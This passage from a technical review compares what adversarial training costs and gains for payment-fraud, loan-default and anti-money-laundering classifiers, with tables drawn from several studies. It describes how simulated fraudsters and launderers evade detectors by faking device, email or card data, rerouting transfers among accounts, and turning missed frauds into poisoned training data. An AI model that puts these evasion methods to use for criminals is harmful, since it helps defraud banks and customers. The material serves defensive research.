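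Hardening raised false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. These must be relative increases, because the team ruled out any setting that more than doubled the false positive rate. The standard models already flagged 4.4% to 9.4% of honest transfers, since the team had tuned them to treat a missed fraud as about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. For a firm with 998,000 honest transactions and a 5% false positive rate, hardening would add between 6,700 and 41,000 false positives to the existing 49,900. Honest customers get flagged because some of their payments, such as one made from a hotel to a new landlord, look very much like the artificial frauds. Recall on ordinary frauds mostly held steady.

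To measure the gain in robustness, Paladini and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls 30 victims' accounts for two months. The attacker tests each transfer on a substitute model and sends only those that pass. Any fraud the bank misses enters its next training set labelled as legitimate, so evasion turns into poisoning and the attacker can gradually steal more. The table shows the average amount stolen by an attacker who knows nothing about the bank's model.

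| Model | Standard false positive rate | Stolen, standard model | Stolen, hardened model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 5.0% | €186,700 | €1,300 | −99% |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €54,700 | €3,800 | −93% |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €290,800 | €25,000 | −91% |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,500 | €63,000 | −75% |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €266,800 | €113,900 | −57% |
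| Random forest with an anomaly detector | 9.4% | €52,800 | €49,500 | −6% |

Some of this protection may come from flagging more transfers. The team didn't reset the thresholds after hardening the models. Before hardening, the two models that lost the least money also flagged the most honest customers. A fair comparison would lower the standard model's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the hardened one.

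But that probably doesn't explain the XGBoost result. Even with the largest reported increase, the hardened XGBoost model would flag about 9.2% of legitimate transfers. The random forest with an anomaly detector flagged 9.4% before hardening, and it lost about 40 times as much money.

An attacker with an exact copy of the hardened XGBoost model could test transfers on it in advance, so nearly every transfer they sent still got through. But fewer transfers could pass the model, and the average theft fell from about €424,000 to €102,000.

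The study also tested adversarial training on the neural network using FGSM, a single-step attack from image recognition. The attacker without inside knowledge stole 13% more from the network trained this way than from the undefended one. The team's own method cut the theft by 57%. FGSM changes the engineered features directly, so it may produce values that no sequence of real transfers could. The comparison favours the team's own method, because the same team designed both the attack and the defence and knew which fields the attacker would leave unchanged.

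### Budgets in dollars, and leaving features out

Kireev and colleagues defined the attacker's budget in dollars. On the IEEE-CIS online payments data, they compared adversarial training with leaving out the three features an attacker could change. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, and adversarial training for the largest budget, $30, lowered it further.

The prices explain most of this. Faking the type of device costs the fraudster $0.10, a new email domain $0.20, and a different type of payment card $20. At the smaller budgets of $1, $3 and $10, the fraudster can change the device and the email but not the card, so a hardened model can still use the card type. All three changes together cost $20.30, so a fraudster with $30 can choose any combination. A model that has to withstand every combination can learn very little from any of the three features, and at best it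 would do about as well as a model without them.

Two details of the training method probably pushed it below that level. To use gradients, the method treats categories as numbers and lets the attack change them by any amount within its budget. The formula as written allows a device entry that should be 0 or 1 to go far beyond 1, since $30 covers 300 steps at $0.10 each. Training the model to resist such impossible payments lowers its accuracy. The published procedure also alters every record in a batch, including those of honest customers, who have no reason to disguise anything.

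A second version of the defence sets the attacker's assumed budget for each payment according to the profit at stake. If fraudsters want to clear at least $50, they won't alter a $40 payment, but they can spend $10 on a $60 payment, enough for a new device and email, and can make all three changes to a $100 payment. The model can therefore keep using clues that are cheap to fake on small payments, where faking them wouldn't be profitable enough. Against profit-seeking attackers, this version was consistently more robust than the fixed-budget version at the same accuracy, and it did about as well against attackers with a fixed budget.

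On the Home Credit loan applications, the choice mattered more. Training with a fixed budget hardly helped against profit-seeking attackers, and some settings increased their profit. Training against applicants who wanted to gain at least $1 million cut the success rate of attacks by 40% without reducing accuracy, because it protected only the largest loans.

A weakness of the profit-based version is that it assumes the fraudster can't change the transaction amount. When Kireev and colleagues let the fraudster change it, the adversarially trained models still did better than the standard one, but stricter training no longer reduced the number of successful attacks.

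How much accuracy a bank loses by removing features depends on how informative the remaining features are. On a dataset of Twitter accounts, removing every feature a bot owner could buy lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so hardening offered no advantage over removal. Removal also works with any type of model, whereas this hardening method needs gradients. The team could therefore harden only its neural network, TabNet, although its undefended boosted trees were more accurate on the online payments, at 83%.

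Removing a feature makes most sense when a fraudster can change it freely and cheaply, and less when changes are limited or expensive. In the two-feature example, where the thief could lower the amount only so far, the classifier that ignored the amount caught 30% of altered frauds, while the hardened one caught 38%. Removal also depends entirely on the bank correctly identifying which features criminals can change. If it wrongly treats account age as fixed, removing the device type won't protect it from a fraudster with an aged account.

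### Loans, where hardening nearly always changed the threshold

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested five neural networks designed for tabular data on 1.2 million Lending Club loans, about a fifth of which had defaulted. The attack, from the same team's *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), tries a gradient method first and then an evolutionary search. It alters only defaulted loans that the model had correctly flagged, and an altered record that breaks the rules linking its fields counts as a failed attack.

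Measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. The undefended TabTransformer network caught 69.5% of bad loans when not attacked and at least 69.2% under either of two older gradient attacks, so it looked almost perfectly robust. The new gradient method lowered the share to 27.1%, and the full combination of attacks lowered it to 7.9%.

The next table compares standard and hardened versions of each network. The benchmark's main results label the last two columns "accuracy", but the figures cover only bad loans and closely match the recall in its detailed results.

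| Network | AUC, clean | Bad loans caught, clean | Bad loans caught, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 0.717 → 0.711 | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| RLN | 0.719 → 0.716 | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% |
| VIME | 0.714 → 0.713 | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
| STG | 0.709 → 0.679 | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% |
| TabNet | 0.722 → 0.656 | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |

Hardening improved TabTransformer on attacked loans but not on clean ones, despite first appearances. Its overall accuracy on clean loans fell from 63.3% to 59.0%, and its precision from 31.4% to 29.3%. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 45% of good borrowers after hardening, up from 38%. If the scores of good and bad loans roughly follow normal distributions, the standard network would have caught about 75% of bad loans at that higher rate, one or two percentage points more than the hardened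 network did. In the Twente study, which used the same lender's loans, hardening with FGSM instead made a network flag fewer borrowers and so look more accurate.

The 62-point gain under attack is far too large for a slightly stricter threshold to explain. RLN gained 63 points with an even smaller loss of AUC. FraudBench also found its largest gain on Lending Club data.

The hardened TabNet flagged no loans, which raised its accuracy over all loans from 65.6% to 79.9%. Its AUC of 0.656 means that it could still rank bad loans above good ones, though less well than before. STG's fall to 15.6% is also largely due to a change of threshold, with some loss of ranking ability. Adversarial training tends to push the decision boundary towards the rarer class, and the benchmark didn't adjust the threshold to compensate. A lender that kept the default threshold for either hardened network would approve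 nearly every bad loan. With new thresholds, both networks would catch many more bad loans, but the benchmark doesn't report how they would then perform under attack.

The training method may have made such shifts more likely. Simonetto and colleagues altered a random half of the training records, while the Feedzai team altered 5% of the fraudulent payments and none of the legitimate ones.

They also added artificial loans to the training data, using six generators. For the hardened TabTransformer, all six lowered AUC on clean loans, from 0.711 to between 0.688 and 0.702. No generator was best for every network, so a lender would have to test them on its own model.

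### Fake business accounts at Amazon

In one recent experiment, hardening appears to have improved results on real, unaltered records. *ProFraudGuard* (Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that looks for fraudulent business registrations rather than fraudulent payments. When an account opens, the detector has little more than a business name, an email address and some features calculated from them.

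A language model writes fake registrations, and the detector trains on them as examples of fraud. The language model's reward rises for a low fraud score, novelty and correct formatting, and falls for copying legitimate businesses. The two train alternately for six rounds, with the detector learning to spot the current fakes and the language model learning to get past the improved detector.

The team compared three detectors on about 18,000 registrations from a later month, which investigators had labelled.

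| Detector | PR-AUC | Precision among the riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on past registrations only | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Plus 50,000 fakes written once | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Plus fakes that adapt in each round | 0.59 | 0.91 |

Training on fake examples generated once made the detector worse than training on none. Singh and colleagues attribute this to badly formatted and repetitive examples. Adaptive fakes eventually helped, but PR-AUC first dropped by almost 11%, so a team judging the method by its first rounds might have abandoned it. Among the roughly 1,800 registrations ranked riskiest, the number of legitimate businesses fell from about 250 to about 160.

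Newer data may account for part of the hardened detector's improvement, because both retrained detectors were also trained on three months of newer registrations that the original hadn't had. It can't be the whole explanation, since the detector trained with static fakes had the same newer data and got worse. The gain looked smaller in a separate week of live data, where the original detector found 18.5% more fraud than Amazon's earlier systems had caught and the hardened one added another 3.1%.

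The study reports no false positive rate and no separate test under attack, so it doesn't show how robust the detector became. Some of the later registrations may well have come from fraudsters who were adapting, in which case the higher score combines performance without attacks and a gain in robustness. The language model also generates its fakes from scratch, whereas the other studies alter real records, so the better results may partly come from giving a detector with little information a larger supply of varied examples.

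### Clean cost and robustness gain side by side

The measures in the table below can't be converted into one another, so results can't be compared across rows. Each arrow points from the standard model's result to the defended model's.

| Study and defence | Clean measure | Clean result | Attacked measure | Attacked result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues, hardened boosted trees | Partial AUC up to a 1% false positive rate | 4–7% lower | Same measure, moderate attacks | Avoids a drop of about 30% |
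| Paladini and colleagues, six hardened models | False positive rate, thresholds not reset | 13–83% higher | Money stolen by an attacker without inside knowledge | 6–99% lower |
| Kireev and colleagues, mutable features removed | Accuracy, guessing scores 50% | 75.5% → 68.5% | Changes to the removed features | No effect on the model |
| Kireev and colleagues, hardened for a $30 budget | Accuracy, guessing scores 50% | 75.5% → below 68.5% | Attacks costing up to $30 | Few succeed |
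| Simonetto and colleagues, hardened TabTransformer | AUC | 0.717 → 0.711 | Bad loans caught | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| Simonetto and colleagues, hardened TabNet | AUC | 0.722 → 0.656 | Bad loans caught, threshold not reset | 0.4% → 0.0% |
| Singh and colleagues, adaptive fakes | PR-AUC on later registrations | 0.47 → 0.59 | None | Not measured |

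## Results for money-laundering classifiers

Only one published study appears to have measured both the accuracy a money-laundering detector loses through adversarial training and the robustness it gains. The study, from Delft University of Technology in October 2026, uses simulated transfers. Its criminals change where the money goes but leave alone the details of a payment, such as its amount or device, that criminals changed in most of the payment-fraud studies.

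### Laundering as a network of transfers

Unlike the use of a stolen card, money laundering can seldom be detected from a single transaction, because the evidence lies in how transfers connect. *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021) describes layering, in which launderers pass illegal funds through many parties to prevent detection. They may spread money from one account across many and then gather it again, or send it in a circle.

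Researchers therefore often represent accounts as points and transfers as arrows between them. Two accounts can have many arrows between them, each with its own amount and time. A graph neural network is a classifier built for such data. As Heijmans (2026) describes in *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks*, the network starts with a list of numbers describing each account. Each layer updates an account's list using the lists of the accounts it has dealt with. After two layers, an account's list reflects accounts up to two transfers away.

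Launderers can also try to evade a graph neural network by rerouting a transfer. Suppose a launderer sends €9,000 from account A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If the last transfer goes instead to D, another account the launderer controls, the transfers no longer form a circle. The sender, amount and time are the same, so a classifier that used only those would give the last transfer the same score. A graph neural network also uses the surrounding transfers, so it may now score the transfer as legitimate. The change can also affect the scores of honest customers who deal with D, since those scores depend partly on D's other transfers.

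### Launderers who reroute their own transfers

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, hardened a graph neural network on IBM's synthetic anti-money-laundering data. Their main test used the Small HI dataset, which has about 5.1 million transfers (0.10% illicit), and the Small LI dataset, which has 6.9 million (0.05% illicit). They trained the network on the earliest transfers and tested it on the latest.

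The attacker in this test can change only the receiver of an illicit transfer, and the new receiver must be another criminal account, meaning one that sends or receives at least one illicit transfer in the data. On Small HI, the attacker can redirect 1,611 illicit transfers in the test period among 6,357 accounts. It can't add accounts or transfers. But it has white-box access to the model and knows the whole transaction network and the labels.

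Rerouting is all or nothing, so it has no gradient for an attack to follow. The team got round this by splitting each transfer into shares while the search runs. Transfer $j$ has a probability $p_j$ of changing receiver, and $Q_{ji}$ is the probability that account $i$ is the new one:

$$\text{share to the original receiver} = 1-p_j, \qquad \text{share to account } i = p_j\,Q_{ji}, \qquad \sum_j p_j \le \Delta$$

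Here $\Delta$ is the number of transfers the attacker may reroute. With $p_j = 0.4$ and $Q_{ji} = 0.5$, the original receiver gets 60% of the transfer and account $i$ gets 20%. The attack adjusts these shares to make the model's errors as large as possible. It then draws 50 sets of reroutings, in which each transfer goes entirely to one account, and keeps the set that lowers PR-AUC most.

The standard model lost less than 5% of its PR-AUC when launderers rerouted up to 5% of their transfers, and up to 20% when they rerouted half. Random rerouting among the same accounts lowered PR-AUC much less, so which transfers are rerouted, and to which receivers, matters more than how many.

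The team then continued training the standard model on networks in which the attack had rerouted 20% of the illicit transfers, generating new attacks for each pass through the data. This removed most of the performance loss. Even with half of the illicit transfers rerouted, the hardened model lost only about as much performance as the standard model had lost under random rerouting. Its losses also stopped growing between 20% and 50%. Training against a 10% attack protected the Small HI model less well, and its losses kept growing as the attack went beyond 10%.

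Hardening had little effect on clean data, changing PR-AUC by at most 1.3 percentage points. PR-AUC rose in the models trained against 20% attacks and fell in the one trained against a 10% attack. The losses under attack are relative, so they can't be compared directly with these percentage-point changes. For example, a model with a clean PR-AUC of 0.50 would lose ten points if it lost a fifth of its PR-AUC.

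On these figures, hardening looks worthwhile mainly for a bank whose launderers reroute a large share of their transfers. When they reroute less than 5%, there is little loss to prevent. The loss also depends on the model. When launderers rerouted half of their transfers, a second kind of graph neural network lost about 3% of its PR-AUC on Small HI and about 24% on Small LI. The team didn't report results for hardening this second model on the AML data.

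### An attacker who can reroute anything

Heijmans and colleagues repeated the experiment with an attacker who could send any transfer, legal or not, to any account. They describe this attacker as implausible, since no launderer can redirect payments between strangers. They also added two larger datasets, Medium HI and Medium LI, each with more than 31 million transfers.

| | Launderers reroute their own transfers | Attacker reroutes any transfer |
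|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 2 | 4 |
| Largest attack | 50% of illicit transfers | 10% of all transfers |
| PR-AUC lost by the standard model | Up to 20% | 39–70% |
| PR-AUC lost to random rerouting | Much less | 19–64% |
| Transfers altered in training | 20% of illicit transfers | 5% of all transfers |
| Effect of hardening on clean PR-AUC | Changes of at most 1.3 points, up or down | 2.0–6.5 points lower |

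The percentages in the two columns correspond to very different numbers of rerouted transfers. The test period of Small HI has about 860,000 transfers, so the largest attack in the right-hand column reroutes about 86,000 of them, compared with about 800 for the largest in the left-hand column.

Hardening helped against the strongest attacks on all four datasets, but on Small HI and Medium LI the hardened model did worse than the standard one until the attacker rerouted more than 2% of all transfers. On Small HI, 2% is about 17,000 transfers, more than ten times the number of illicit ones. Even the smallest attack tested, at 0.5%, could have rerouted every illicit transfer, and the hardened model still did worse. The attack also rerouted honest transfers, however, so it may not have been the most damaging one possible with that budget.

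The extra loss of performance on clean data comes from training against an attacker who can redirect honest customers' payments, which launderers can't do. In the training networks, honest customers' payments also arrive at the wrong accounts, so the receiver becomes less reliable as evidence about anyone, and the model probably learns to give it less weight. The two-feature example had the same problem when the bank altered honest payments as well as frauds.

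The amount of rerouting probably also adds to the loss in performance. On Small HI, 5% of the training transfers is about 160,000, while 20% of the illicit ones is at most about 700. Because the study changed both who could reroute and how much, it can't show how much each contributed. A bank that looked only at the results for the unrestricted attacker could reject adversarial training because of a loss that a more realistic version might avoid.

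### An artificial network with no clean cost

Training against an unrealistic attacker doesn't always reduce performance on clean data much. In a separate experiment, Heijmans and colleagues trained a network to recognise 11 patterns, such as circles of two to six accounts, in artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 transfers. The attacker could again redirect any transfer. Rerouting 10% of transfers lowered the standard model's average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%. The hardened models kept about 88% under the same attack and stayed near 99% on clean data. Training against attacks on 0.5% of transfers gave most of the benefit.

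This is probably because an account either belongs to a circle of three or it doesn't, and the network contains all the information needed to tell. Real laundering can look like honest business, so a model can lose more performance when it stops relying on a useful clue. Some of the drop under attack may also not be due to evasion, because the study's formula keeps the original labels. An account may still be counted as part of a circle that the attack has broken.

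The experiment also tested whether a defender could notice the rerouting by counting short circles. The number of circles of length $c$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A^c)}{c}$$

for lengths two and three, where $A$ records which accounts send money to which, and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the entries on the diagonal of a matrix. The team penalised the attack for changing these counts. With a small penalty, the attack kept them much closer to their original values, and the model's PR-AUC under attack recovered by less than a point. Monitoring short circles would therefore do little to stop an attacker who knew about it, although other statistics might still reveal the rerouting. The AML experiments didn't use the penalty.

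### Weaknesses in the Delft evidence

The small drop in PR-AUC on clean data is the least certain part of the result. Heijmans and colleagues trained one standard model per AML dataset and repeated only the attacks, three times each. Their error bands therefore show how much the attacks varied, but not how much PR-AUC would change if they trained the same model again. In FraudBench, the standard deviation between training runs was 3.3 points for the standard network on online payments. If the variation here is similar, the 1.3-point drop could easily be chance.

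The hardened models also had up to 20 more passes through the training data than the standard ones. Giving a standard model the same extra training on unaltered transfers would show whether the hardening or the extra training raised clean PR-AUC.

The study reports no false positive rates, though it advises practitioners to monitor them on both clean and attacked data. PR-AUC can't replace them because it averages precision over all levels of recall. On Small HI, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate would add about 860 false alarms in the test period, more than half the number of illicit transfers. The study also counts each transfer separately, although one alarm may be enough for a bank to investigate the whole account.

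Even the more realistic attacker is unusual because it coordinates every criminal account in the data, as if all the launderers worked together. Its rules also don't require the money to arrive where the launderer needs it, or prevent an account from passing on funds it never received. *The Impact of Realistic Laundering Subgraph Perturbations* (Clark, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the same university, models laundering more carefully. Its launderers don't know the model, each group acts alone, and the money starts and ends in roughly the same places. They can insert intermediaries and merge or split accounts.

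Clark tested two trained graph neural networks on 78 altered versions of Small HI and found that such changes can affect their performance. A similar test would be useful for the Delft models, which were trained and tested on the same kind of attack. Their losses may have stopped growing beyond 20% because the models had become generally robust, or because they had learned to recognise that attack's rerouting. Testing them on an attack that adds intermediaries would help distinguish these explanations. Heijmans and colleagues also suggest combining rerouting with changes to amounts and times, since a model hardened against one may remain vulnerable to the other.

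Simulated data could make both the detector and the defence look better than they would be in a bank. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing transaction-network datasets build laundering from fixed templates, which makes models look more robust than they are. *TRACK* (2026) warns that synthetic labels may lack the noise and reporting delays of working AML systems. The Delft method also needs labels for its training attack, to identify illicit transfers and criminal accounts, so in training a bank could reroute only the laundering it had already found.

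A bank also has access to less of the network. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that each institution can observe only its own transactions and that they share little data. A launderer can therefore route money through another bank, where the first bank can't follow it. The simulated attacker always moves money between accounts that the detector can follow, so the study doesn't test how well hardening works when part of the trail is missing.

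### Tests on real bank customers

No published study appears to have tested adversarial training on a bank's real AML data. Banks keep those records confidential, so researchers have no public dataset. Huda, Foo and colleagues (2025), who built another laundering simulator and detector in *AMLNet*, call evaluation on real bank data an open challenge. The closest substitutes are studies that use real transactions to predict something other than laundering.

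Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, used customers' transaction histories from three large financial institutions. Their models took each history as a sequence of purchases and predicted the customer's age group, or whether the customer would leave or default on a loan. In the more realistic tests, the attacker could only add new purchases to the end of a history, and chose them using a substitute model. On one dataset, two added purchases changed the predicted age group of 88% of customers. The amounts spent made little difference, so the attack could be cheap.

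Adding about 15,000 altered histories to the training data made the model robust to most of the attacks. One attack still worked, though less well. It used a language model trained on transactions to choose plausible purchases, whereas the gradient attacks kept inserting the same few types of purchase. The results cover the model's performance under attack but not how the added training affected its performance on unaltered histories.

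Two years later, one of those researchers, Alexey Zaytsev, helped to run a competition in which teams attacked and defended models that predict loan defaults. Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an attack-defense game*, describe the results. Each customer had at least 300 transactions, and attackers could change up to ten. The winning defence combined several boosted-tree models with a filter that removed transactions likely to be fake. The organisers scored models on two halves of the test data, one of which stayed hidden from the teams:

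| Model | AUC on clean data, visible half | AUC on clean data, hidden half |
|---|---|---|
| Single boosted-tree model | 0.742 | 0.728 |
| Same approach, without features the attacker can change | 0.688 | 0.631 |
| Winning ensemble with filter | 0.753 | 0.720 |

Leaving out the features an attacker could change lowered AUC by 5 to 10 points, another sign that such features can be hard to replace. The filter had little or no effect on performance on clean data. Zaytsev and colleagues write that it didn't weaken the model there, unlike other methods they had tried, for which they cite work on adversarial training. They give no figures for that comparison, and the winning ensemble scored slightly below the single model on the hidden half.

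An attack designed to fool the single model reduced that model's AUC to 0.378, while the ensemble's AUC was 0.716. The ensemble had an easier test because none of the attacks in the comparison targeted the ensemble and its filter together. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for transactions that passed it.

### Tests on Ethereum

Anyone can download real transfers from Ethereum, a public blockchain, and some known scams are labelled. Most research on this data concerns phishing, where victims send money to a fraudster, who can reroute funds much as a launderer can. *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024) tested three ordinary classifiers, including a random forest. After simple changes to details such as the addresses and the amount, the random forest recognised 1.3% of phishing transactions, down from 96.3%.

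Another test changed only the sender and receiver addresses. None of the classifiers then detected any phishing or other scams, but each was still 80% accurate overall because most of the transactions were harmless. The paper nevertheless recommends relying on address features, on the grounds that they resist manipulation. It also recommends adversarial training but reports no results for it, either on unaltered transactions or under attack.

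*Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, 2026) does report false positives, but for a different defence. Its detector learns, without fraud labels, how wallets normally resemble the wallets they deal with, and flags those that don't fit. On about 153,000 Ethereum wallets, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 97% of simulated attackers who had linked themselves to ten of the best-connected legitimate wallets. Simulated gradual changes in customers' behaviour raised the false positive rate to 6.1%.

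Even a 5% false-positive rate is high when only 0.7% of wallets belong to phishers. Across the whole dataset, the detector would flag about 7,600 legitimate wallets and at most 1,070 phishing ones, so its precision would be at most about 12%. It also becomes less effective as an attacker builds up genuine connections, which a launderer may already have through a legitimate business.

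## The computing cost of adversarial training

Training a neural network alternates between a forward pass, which scores a batch of records, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the model's parameters to improve the scores. A gradient attack uses the same two passes to compute how to change the records instead. An attack of $K$ steps therefore adds about $K$ pairs of passes to the one pair in an ordinary update. If a bank attacks every record at every update with ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation.

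If ten of every eleven steps go to generating altered examples, that work would take about 91% of the time spent on each batch. This is consistent with timings from image detection in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), where generating the altered pictures took 85–99% of that time.

### How the multiple falls

Attacking fewer records, or attacking them less often, quickly lowers the multiple. Let $a$ be the share of records attacked, $E$ the number of epochs (passes through the data) in ordinary training, and $E_f$ the number of epochs of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The table covers all the computation, including training a standard model where the procedure needs one.

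| Procedure | Work relative to standard training | With $K=10$ and $E=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attack every record at every update | $1+K$ | 11 |
| Fine-tune a standard model for 25 epochs, attacking every record | $1+\frac{E_f}{E}(1+K)$ | 3.75 |
| Attack every record once, then retrain from scratch | $2+\frac{K}{E}$ | 2.1 |
| Attack 5% of records at every update | $1+aK$ | 1.5 |

These figures assume that altered records replace the originals. Keeping both adds one more pair of passes for each altered record.

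Because fraud is rare, the method in the last row takes even less computation. Melo and colleagues altered 5% of the frauds in their training data, and frauds were 1.2% of payments, so the altered frauds made up only 0.06% of the records. Altering that share with a ten-step attack would add 0.6% to the computation needed to train a neural network.

At the other extreme, Kireev and colleagues ran a 20-step attack on every IEEE-CIS payment record in each of 400 training epochs. Each record went through 8,400 pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with 400 in ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

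In the money-laundering study from Delft, Heijmans and colleagues trained a standard network for at most 80 epochs, then fine-tuned it with adversarial training for at most 20 more, using up to 30 attack steps in each of the added epochs. If an attack step took as long as a full pass through the training data, the whole process at these limits would take 8.75 times as much computing as standard training alone. Adversarial training for all 80 epochs from the start would take 31 times as much.

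Generating the altered records only once takes little compute, but they exploit the errors of the model as it was before training changed it. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) added records of this kind to the training data to harden XGBoost on cybersecurity data. On phishing data, the model's robustness score rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under the attack used for training, but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under a different attack.

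### Why transactions and tree models take longer

Counting passes is a workable measure of computation for neural networks, but attacks on decision trees can't use gradients and need many model scores instead. When comparing attacks, Melo and colleagues gave random search 500 tries per fraud. Their preferred greedy search tests a range of values for every changeable field before making a change, so it needs more scores than a search that picks one field at random.

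Scoring can also be slower for some models. Zeng and colleagues timed Square Attack on three kinds of model in FraudBench. The attack took 4 to 21 times as long on XGBoost as on the neural network, depending on the dataset, and 7 to 27 times as long on an ensemble containing both. The largest gaps were on IEEE-CIS, which has 537 inputs after processing. Software and hardware may explain part of the difference, since neural networks are well suited to scoring large batches at once. HopSkipJump required too much computation to run in full, even on a tenth of each dataset. Zeng and colleagues ran it only on XGBoost, with three runs on one dataset, two on another, one on a third and none on the fourth.

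Attacking neural networks for tabular data can also take a lot of computation. Kireev and colleagues designed a search that respects prices and valid categories, but it needs thousands of model queries for each altered record, which can take seconds. At one second per record, altering all 590,000 IEEE-CIS payments once would take nearly seven days on one processor. Repeating this in each of 400 epochs would take more than seven years. Altering only the frauds, which are 3.5% of the payments, would reduce that to about 96 days.

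They used this search only for testing and trained against a gradient approximation, which takes 20 steps instead of thousands of queries but allows payments that couldn't exist. They also found that keeping only the best candidate at each stage of the search succeeded as often as keeping the best 100, and at a $10 budget it took about a sixth of the time.

Historical features add another kind of work, because every shift in a payment's time changes the card's and the shop's totals. A search that considers 50 delays would have to recalculate those totals 50 times for one fraudulent payment.

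Melo and colleagues avoided most of this by estimating the totals with look-up tables and regression models. Random search still took four times as long when it could shift payment times. The team therefore left time shifts out of its other attack comparisons and used them in adversarial training at only two attack budgets.

### Robust trees without altered records

Some tree methods account for the worst case when they choose each split, so they don't have to search for altered records. For example, a tree might split payments at €500. If an attacker can change an amount by up to €20, a payment of €510 could end up on either side. When a robust method evaluates that split, it counts such payments on whichever side is worse for the model.

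Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, timed several of these methods on up to 10,000 IEEE-CIS payments, using one processor core. The table gives medians over seven repetitions.

| Method | Training time | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.32 s | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Robust random forest | 2.20 s | 0.76 | 0.73 |
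| Groot, another robust forest | 2.51 s | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Boosted trees | 2.20 s | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Robust Trees, a boosted method | 3.14 s | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Robust Boost, a boosted method | 2,823 s | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The robust forests took seven to eight times as long to train as an ordinary forest, or about as long as ordinary boosted trees took. Robust Boost took almost 1,300 times as long as the boosted trees and was only slightly more accurate under attack than Groot. Another method, Treant, couldn't finish within the 48 hours allowed for training, tuning and testing.

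The times are encouraging, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for fraud detection. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the more common class, and they don't report recall. The simulated attacker could also change each feature independently, but only by a tiny amount. It could therefore change a card's hourly total without changing any payment, but couldn't swap one card for another.

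### Cheaper training for neural networks

A single-step attack needs two pairs of passes per update instead of $K+1$. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast training methods on the same image network with the same settings. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Time | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
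|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (multi-step), with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 82.4% | 50.5% |
| LIET (single-step) | 2,605 s | 80.7% | 50.0% |
| "Free" training | 1,979 s | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| FGSM with a random start (single-step) | 1,902 s | 77.7% | 43.1% |
| The same, with smoother convergence | 1,824 s | 80.5% | 48.6% |

LIET, which removes label information during training, took 37% as long as multi-step training and performed within half a point of it under attack. "Free" training goes through each batch several times, and each backward pass gives the gradients for changing both the model and the records. *DeepTrust* (2025) adapts this method to tables of yes-or-no features for detecting Android malware, so it isn't limited to images.

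Single-step training can fail suddenly, however. *SORA* (2026) describes how robustness to multi-step attacks can fall to 0% within a few epochs while robustness to the single-step attack rises rapidly. One method in Pan and Yao's comparison, ELLE, averaged 32% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. A bank that trains with a single-step attack to save time still has to test with multi-step attacks, because testing only with the training attack would show robustness improving during such a failure.

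Some of the faster methods also need more memory. On a larger image dataset, a method that starts each attack from gradients saved earlier in training used 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for multi-step training. LIET used about as much as multi-step training.

### Memory for transaction networks

In the Delft study, memory was a more immediate obstacle than time. The attack scores every possible new receiver of every transfer. The Small HI dataset has about 5.1 million transfers and 515,000 accounts, which makes 2.6 trillion scores. Storing them at four bytes each would take more than ten terabytes.

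Heijmans and colleagues therefore work on one block of transfers and receivers at a time. Once at least half of the transfers in the block have some probability of rerouting, the program discards the least promising half and draws new ones. For the attacker who could reroute anything, a block held 400,000 transfers and 512 possible receivers, or about 205 million scores, which take up 0.8 GB. The size of the block doesn't depend on the size of the network. The program redrew the block up to 10 times per attack in training and 30 times in testing.

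The more realistic attacker also took far less computation to simulate. Launderers who could only reroute their own transfers among criminal accounts had 1,611 transfers and 6,357 accounts to choose from in the test period. The scores for all the combinations, about 10 million, fit into one 41 MB block with no redrawing.

### Time per decision

Adversarial training happens before the model goes into use, so it doesn't slow the scoring of payments if the model stays the same size. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) makes this point about image detectors. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) finds that its training-time defence makes training moderately longer but adds no computation afterwards. The paper's other defence corrects suspicious inputs as they arrive, which takes extra time and memory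 for each decision.

Boosted trees are a partial exception, because the Feedzai method continues training by adding trees. If hardening took the illustrative bank's model from 250 trees to 300, evaluating the trees would take about 20% longer. That may matter little within a limit of 200 milliseconds, because fetching the card's history could take most of that time. Defences that run a second model alongside the first, as GAMER does, roughly double the scoring work.

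### Tuning, testing and retraining

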